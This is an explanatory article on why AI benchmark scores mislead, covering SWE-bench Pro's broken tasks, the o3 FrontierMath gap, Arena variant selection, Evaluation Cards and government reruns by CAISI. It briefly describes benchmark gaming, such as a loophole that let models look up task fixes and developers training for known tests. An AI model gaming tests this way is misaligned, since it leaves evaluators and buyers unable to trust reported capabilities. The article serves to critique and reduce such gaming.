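Before OpenAI found problems in Pro, CAIS, Datacurve and Artificial Analysis had objected to the loophole that let models look up the fixes. The loophole is a different fault from broken tasks, so their objections don't confirm OpenAI's figure of 30%, but they show that people outside OpenAI had reasons to distrust the scores. Dropping Pro also didn't give OpenAI the lead. The Decoder reports that after Artificial Analysis replaced Pro, Fable 5 still came first in the coding index, ahead of GPT-5.5 by 77 to 76.

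OpenAI has also questioned a test that made its own model look good, ExploitBench. Its launch post for GPT-6 Astra also included Humanity's Last Exam, on which the model scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

A company may look for faults sooner in a test where it trails its competitors, and may keep using a test it ought to drop if it is ahead. That could explain both the timing of OpenAI's audit and Anthropic's decision to keep Pro in its September summary. But these motives don't affect whether the faults are real. In one Pro task, the description specifies a single space but the hidden test requires two, which anyone can see is unfair.

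### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

The SWE-bench withdrawals cast doubt on hundreds of scores without correcting any of them. In an older case, from December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, when no other model had solved more than 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and within days Epoch AI tested the released model and got about 10%.

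The 15-point gap had several possible causes. OpenAI had tested an unreleased version of o3, with settings that let it compute for much longer on each problem. It had also used a set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290.

The change of problems can explain only part of the gap. Ten percent of 290 is 29 problems. Suppose that the later set contained all 180 of the original problems, and that every one of the 29 successes was among them. The released model's score on the original set would then have been

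29 / 180 ≈ 16%

which is still nine points below 25%. If its successes were spread evenly over the 290 problems, the change of test set explains none of the gap. So at least nine points, and perhaps all 15, came from the model version, the computing power, the harness or luck.

Nobody has published a test that separates these causes, but results on another benchmark suggest that version and computing power mattered a lot. The ARC Prize Foundation had tested the December version of o3 on its ARC-AGI puzzles, where it scored about 76%. The released o3 scored about 53% at medium effort. The foundation said the released o3 was a different model and used less computing power at every available setting.

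OpenAI's original claim wasn't false. When the company announced the 25% score, it disclosed the heavy use of computing power, and TechCrunch pointed out that the December chart also included a lower score close to Epoch AI's. As with Maverick, people remembered the higher score and applied it to the model they could use.

People kept citing OpenAI's 25% after Epoch AI's rerun produced 10%. In June 2025, Emrani (2025) cited the 25% but not the 10% in *The Benchmarks Game*, a conference talk about how companies game benchmarks. Emrani, who runs a company that sells evaluation software, was arguing that OpenAI's figure deserved suspicion, so the lower result would have helped the argument. Emrani objected instead that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and could see its problems. Epoch AI had described a set of problems whose solutions it would withhold from OpenAI, and OpenAI had reportedly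 agreed not to train on the data. The write-up of the talk acknowledges that access to the problems doesn't prove OpenAI trained on them.

A later correction for FrontierMath's faulty problems had the opposite effect. If 43% of the problems o3 faced were faulty, as in the early version of the easier tiers, Epoch AI's rescaling would raise the 10% to about 18% and the 25% to about 44%. A reader could therefore find four defensible figures for o3, depending on the model version and whether the figure allowed for the errors.

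OpenAI reports scores of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 on the second version of Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier. The earlier o3 scores came from different problems, so they can't be used as a baseline for these results.

### What happens to retracted papers

Nobody appears to have measured how often people repeat an AI benchmark score after it has been corrected. Researchers have measured this for scientific papers, which have a much better system for spreading corrections. When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice, and databases such as PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, mark the paper as retracted.

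Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, studied 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed. They collected passages citing these papers from articles whose full text was freely available. Of the 13,252 passages published after the cited paper was retracted, only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. They also found that retraction didn't change how people wrote about the papers.

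Some of the other 94.6% are excusable. A researcher may have finished an article before the retraction and published it afterwards, and mentioning a retracted paper in passing does less harm than basing an argument on it. But even if half of the 94.6% were excusable and left out of the count, only about one in ten of the remaining passages would have acknowledged the retraction.

An uncorrected AI score has less time to mislead people than an uncorrected biomedical paper, because a newer model usually makes the score obsolete within a year, while a biomedical result can stay relevant for decades. But a faulty benchmark keeps producing new scores. DataNorth AI, for example, gave a score of 96.0% for Claude Opus 5, which came out five months after OpenAI had abandoned the test.

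A retraction also has more authority than anything OpenAI could do, because the journal that published the paper declares it unreliable. The Pro benchmark belongs to Scale AI, so OpenAI could only withdraw its recommendation to use it.

### Why the old figure stays

Many scores appear in documents that nobody expects to change, such as a system card, which is a dated record of what a developer found before releasing a model, or a news report about a launch. The publisher could add a note to either, but cannot correct copies of the score in other people's slides and purchasing files. Ganhotra gives the hypothetical example of a sales presentation that an engineering director relies on.

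There is also no register that links a score to its uses. A publisher can find most of the work that cites a scientific paper because the paper has a permanent identifier and other papers list it in their references. Benchmark scores have no such identifier or citations. Searching for "80.3%" would turn up some reports of Fable 5's result on Pro but miss an article that rounded the score to 80%, a composite index that included it, and a shortlist that someone drew up because of it.

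Nobody has a duty to notify those who repeated a score that it has been corrected, even if they know where all the copies are. OpenAI audited Pro, Scale AI owns it, Anthropic published the 80.3% and CodingFleet repeated it. Each controls its own pages. A site that attracts visitors with record scores also has little reason to weaken them later.

There is usually no corrected score to replace the old one. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the results of its audits but not a label for each task. A leaderboard that had saved its results could use those labels to drop the broken tasks and recalculate every score without running a model again, but without them it can calculate only a range for each score.

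Fable 5 scored 80.3% on Pro, which is about 587 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI's engineers judged 249 tasks broken, which leaves 482. Fable 5's score on those 482 could be anywhere from about 70%, if it passed all the broken tasks ((587 − 249) / 482), to 100%, if it passed all 482. GPT-5.5 passed about 428 tasks, so its score on the 482 could be anywhere from 37% to 89%. The ranges overlap, so an outsider can't be certain that Fable 5 would stay ahead. A leaderboard operator has to choose between keeping scores it knows are unreliable and deleting them all.

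## What would stop a bad number at each step?

The best time to stop an inflated score is before anyone publishes it, because corrections rarely reach everywhere the score has been repeated. Benchmark makers have the first chance to stop it, and developers, testing institutes and readers can catch some of what they miss.

### Hidden tasks and fresh tasks

A model can't memorise answers that weren't on the internet when its developer trained it, so a benchmark maker can keep the tasks secret or keep replacing them. Ganhotra notes that LiveCodeBench collects programming problems in time-stamped batches, so that evaluators can test a model on problems newer than its training data. Ganhotra also cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older coding benchmarks. Models did far better on the problems that most resembled their training data than on those that resembled it least, with gaps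 of 32% to 62.5%. Some of that may be because common problems are easier, but the result strongly suggests that seeing similar problems in training raises scores.

Keeping a benchmark's tasks private doesn't stop a developer from raising its score with a generous harness or by reporting the best of many tries. It can also make faulty tests harder to find, because only the benchmark's owner can look for them. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro because it could read the tasks.

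Secret tasks also leak when evaluators use them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so its questions pass through computers it doesn't control. It runs downloadable Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's, on its own servers, so its private tasks are better hidden from DeepSeek than from OpenAI.

### Fewer private tries

A leaderboard could limit how many unreleased variants a developer may test. By the earlier estimate for Arena, testing three equally good variants instead of 27 would reduce the average inflation from about 22 points to nine.

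Fresh votes work better than a limit on variants. If Arena let the developer choose a variant using one set of votes, then discarded those votes and rated the chosen variant on new ones, luck in the selection would not inflate the rating on average, however many variants the developer had tried. The drawback is a delay while people vote again. Arena's "provisional" label is only a partial fix because the old votes stay in the rating.

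Neither remedy would have stopped Llama 4 Maverick's score of 1417, because voters did prefer the version Meta had submitted. A leaderboard also can't count the runs a developer makes on its own computers, so the developer would have to register its plan in advance and report every run.

### Making broad improvement the best strategy

A developer that has never seen the test questions may still know what kind to expect, and train for that kind while neglecting everything else. In *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, Truong, Wang and colleagues look for a test design that removes the incentive to do this.

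They describe testing as a game. Let f(θ) be how well a model θ does on task f, and let μ(f) be the task's importance to society, with all the weights adding up to one. Society wants a model with a high value of

u(θ) = Σ μ(f) × f(θ)

The evaluator knows about only some of the tasks. It announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer picks the model it expects to score best, and then the test takes place.

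If the evaluator announces a fixed list, the developer trains for the list. Truong and colleagues prove that when the list can't cover every task that matters, no scoring rule guarantees the best model for society. But suppose the evaluator secretly draws one task at random from those it knows. The developer now does best by maximising its average performance over everything it thinks might come up. If π(f) is the probability that the developer gives to task f, the main result is

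society's loss ≤ 4B × TV(μ, π)

B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between μ(f) and π(f). If the developer's beliefs match society's priorities, the loss is zero.

Suppose ten kinds of work matter equally, but the evaluator can test only four. If the evaluator publishes the list, the developer will train for those four. If the evaluator draws the tests in secret, a developer that thinks any of the ten might appear will train for all ten, even though six of them can't appear. This works only if the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test, because a developer that guesses the four correctly can train for them alone.

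The guarantee also adds information only when TV is below a quarter, because society can't lose more than B by the definition of B.

Then there is noise. A score based on one task is mostly luck, and a score based on k tasks has a standard deviation of roughly σ/√k, where σ is the spread of the model's results across tasks. Drawing more tasks reduces the noise but shows the developer more of what the evaluator tests. For a developer that starts with the right beliefs, the bound after t rounds is

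society's loss ≤ 4B × kt / (kt + F)

where F is the number of tasks that exist. Take 400 tasks and a model that passes 60% of them. With 25 tasks a round, the score has a standard deviation of about ten points and the bound stays informative for five rounds. With 100 tasks, the standard deviation is about five points and the bound is informative for only one round. Leading models are often a point or two apart, so neither test could rank them reliably.

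Truong and colleagues say that to counter the leak, the evaluator must keep learning too, from users' reports of failures and from audits of neglected areas such as languages. In their model, an evaluator that keeps correcting its coverage can bring the loss back down, and one that corrects quickly can safely reveal more. The worst combination is publishing every task and rarely updating them, which they say is "exactly where many benchmarks sit by default". But updating is slow. They note that HELM, Stanford's benchmark collection, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

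So far the design has worked only in simulation. The researchers inferred eight underlying skills from 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They then hid four of the skills from a simulated evaluator. Random testing brought well-informed simulated developers close to the best result for society, but publishing more tasks that tested the four visible skills did not.

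The design would also need to limit private tries, which the model leaves out, because a developer benefits from trying again when scores are noisy.

### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra's proposal concerns what a leaderboard publishes alongside the score. The rule is "no leaderboard without an audit trail", and the trail should include:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and which tasks they removed
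- which details the tests require without saying so
- what the maintainers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if some are cleaner than others.

The second score would be the most useful item for a reader. It takes little extra work once somebody has labelled the tasks, but the labelling itself takes a lot. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks, for a total of at least 828 reviews covering just over a quarter of the benchmark.

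Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks, such as OpenAI's Expert-SWE. But everything on the list describes the benchmark itself, and many errors arise when someone runs it. Even with a perfect audit trail for Arena, Maverick's score of 1417 could still have come from the wrong model.

Disclosing the details of a run doesn't take much space, and more developers could start doing it now. In the model card for *GLM-5.3*, released in August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai covers its run on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym in one short paragraph. Z.ai lists the harness (Claude Code 2.1.207), the effort setting and the limit on answer length, and says that it ran each of 1,507 tasks once. It also says that it removed the Git history and blocked most websites to prevent cheating.

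### What Evaluation Cards found missing

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) tried to collect such details for the whole field. An evaluation card is a web page that brings together what is known about a benchmark, the model and the run. The researchers based the card's contents on 52 papers about evaluation practice, and interviewed 12 people who produce or use test results. The framework covers five stages: the benchmark's design, preparation for the test, the run, later maintenance, and publication.

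Software collects the data from three places, so nobody has to fill in a form. Benchmark descriptions come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, in which a language model drafts a summary from papers and public code. Results come from Every Eval Ever, a shared database of test runs, and facts about models come from public catalogues. In June 2026 the collection held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

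Each page warns the reader about four things: whether anyone could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. Most of the results did badly:

- Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length.
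- The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the researchers looked for.
- Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.

Where both the developer and an outsider had reported a result, the developer's entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them. This comparison may be unfair to developers, because a setting can be missing from the database if the software didn't pick it up from a footnote. Some developers do publish these settings, as Z.ai does in its card.

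In 94 of 181 groups of scores (51.9%), organisations that had tested the same model by the same method got results that differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Those groups came from a collection of 102,000 results, so a headline saying that half of all AI scores disagree would repeat the mistake reporters made with OpenAI's 59.4%.

GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranges from 84.7% on the site LLM Stats to 98.9% at Artificial Analysis. Elsewhere, Reuel and colleagues trace a GPT-5 score of 99.4% to Artificial Analysis's run of MATH-500. Artificial Analysis's two figures may come from different effort settings, in which case "GPT-5" is too imprecise a name for what it tested.

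In a government test, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified. This score is an example of one with a nearly complete record, which the table compiles from the CAISI page reporting the score and a later CAISI report.

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Score | 74%, or 73.6% ± 2.8 in the later report |
| Model | DeepSeek V4 Pro, at its maximum thinking setting |
| Who measured it, and when | CAISI, April 2026 |
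| Where the model ran | CAISI's own cloud servers, with the developer's recommended settings |
| Harness | The standard agent in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software |
| Budget | 500,000 weighted tokens |
| Tasks | 489, according to the later report |
| Number of tries | Not stated |
| Scoring rule | Share of tasks solved, or share of test cases passed, depending on the report |
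| Status | OpenAI had abandoned the benchmark two months earlier |

Readers most often miss the kind of fact in the last row. Evaluation Cards has a field for it, which records whether a benchmark is still maintained, out of date or replaced. Filling in the field is voluntary, and in June it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

Even a complete card can describe an inflated score, because cards can reveal missing information but not memorised answers. No one has shown that people make better decisions with the cards. Two of the policy specialists interviewed praised them, one because they save time, but the researchers have not yet systematically studied how people use them.

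### What Europe now asks of ESG raters

The empty field shows the limits of voluntary disclosure. The EU has made disclosure compulsory for ESG ratings through *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005*, which has applied since 2 July 2026. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises the raters directly, as its *ESG Rating Providers* explains. Agencies already in business had until 2 November to apply for authorisation, according to Linklaters' *EU ESG Ratings Regulation resources*.

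A rating agency must publish its methods, models and main assumptions, and keep its ratings separate from its other business. ESMA can inspect its offices, fine it or suspend its authorisation. Mondaq's *ESG Ratings Regulation* reports that ESMA dropped some of the disclosures it had planned because they weren't useful enough to justify the work.

Some of the rules cover how others use a rating after the agency publishes it. According to UNEP's summary, *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005*, financial firms must make disclosures when they use ESG ratings in their marketing. An equivalent rule for AI would apply to a cloud company that advertised a model using its developer's score. The ESG regulation exempts third parties that only republish an authorised agency's rating. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA Public Statement* (2026) reports that ESMA had to explain how that exemption would apply between July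 and November, before agencies had been authorised.

The rules are five months old, so it's too early to know whether ratings have improved. Economists have mixed expectations. In *The Market for ESG Ratings*, Azarmsa and Shapiro model two agencies that can each study one subject closely or two superficially. Investors learn more when the agencies specialise, but the ratings then disagree more because they measure different things. Azarmsa and Shapiro therefore want agencies to have to explain their methods, but oppose pushing them to use the same ones. They also expect better disclosure by the rated companies to help, because it would give agencies more reliable facts and make investors less suspicious of a rating that covers only one subject.

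The argument applies quite well to AI. If a regulator made every leaderboard use the same tasks and harness, their scores would match, but every leaderboard would contain the same faulty tests.

A stronger objection to disclosure is that people don't read it. Even Willison missed the word "Experimental" in Maverick's name. Small investors who misread Sustainalytics' inverted scale in 2019 needed a note beside the number, rather than in a methodology document on another page, saying that low was now good. Evaluation Cards addresses this problem by showing a plain-language summary by default and putting the technical details in a second view. More simply, a developer could print the most important qualifier in the same table cell as the score.

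### When a government reruns the test

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reproduced Z.ai's scores on two science and mathematics benchmarks but disagreed with its claim about the model's coding ability. Z.ai had said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 "under similar token consumption". CAISI first reproduced the scores to check that it had set the model up properly, then ran PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

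| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |

GLM-5.2 is about six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public benchmark and 36 behind on the private one. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker at software engineering than even Opus 4.6, which is older than the two models Z.ai had named.

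Opus 4.8 also goes from six points ahead of GPT-5.5 to 17 behind, so PortBench may reward different skills, and it would be wrong to call the extra 30 points inflation. The result still shows that Z.ai's claim about standard coding benchmarks doesn't extend to coding in general.

CAISI's earlier test of DeepSeek V4 Pro caught a different problem, the choice of benchmarks. The model looked about as capable as two-month-old rivals on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, but on CAISI's tests it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

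Reruns are slow and expensive. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report on 17 July, a month after the model came out and long after the launch coverage. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that running HELM once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, even though two companies let the researchers use their models free. Governments also concentrate their testing on dangerous abilities. In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 only for its hacking skills (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

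Readers also have to take PortBench on trust, because CAISI hasn't released the tasks and in May was still promising a full description. The agency, since renamed, isn't neutral either. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its duties working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", where SI stands for super intelligence. The agency's finding that Chinese models lag behind American ones may well be right, but nobody outside can check the part that rests on private tests. Truong and colleagues concede that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability. As a compromise, the evaluator could publish old tasks whenever it replaces them, so that outsiders could at least check past results.

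Someone summarizing CAISI's results could also easily leave out some of its testing choices. It tested the American models' abilities with some of their safeguards turned off, so those scores don't quite reflect what customers get. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

### Six questions before repeating a score

Journalists, buyers and officials usually can't rerun a benchmark, but they can find out what a score refers to. Here are six questions they can ask, with the answers for GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 score of 64.5% on FrontierCode.

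| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who measured it? | OpenAI, which sells the model |
| Which version of the model? | GPT-6 Astra, at whichever effort setting scored highest |
| Which harness? | One with an added instruction to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files |
| How many tries? | The best of several effort settings; OpenAI doesn't say how many |
| Which tasks? | The extended version of FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 programming tasks |
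| Has anyone withdrawn or replaced it? | FrontierCode 2.0 was in use by November |

A reporter could then accurately write that, in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.5% on the extended FrontierCode benchmark at its best effort setting, with an added instruction to leave unrelated code alone. The reporter should leave out the comparison with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic tested without such an instruction. With 150 tasks, chance could move the score of a single run by about four points. CAISI warns in its guidance on statistics that benchmark reports often don't quantify this kind of uncertainty.

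Buyers can put the same questions in a contract and require the supplier to deliver the version that earned the score. American agencies may get some help with this, since NIST says CAISI has agreed to support the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, in evaluating AI during procurement.

Asking the second question would have exposed the problem with Maverick's score of 1417, and asking the last would have done the same for the SWE-bench Verified scores that people were still quoting in July. None of the six questions would reveal memorised answers on a benchmark that everyone still trusts, so a buyer also needs to test the model on its own unpublished work. No study appears to have tested whether a list like this changes what people publish or buy.

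When the answers aren't public, as with GPT-5.5's 73.1% on Expert-SWE, a journalist can leave out the percentage and still report that OpenAI says the model beat its predecessor on a private test.
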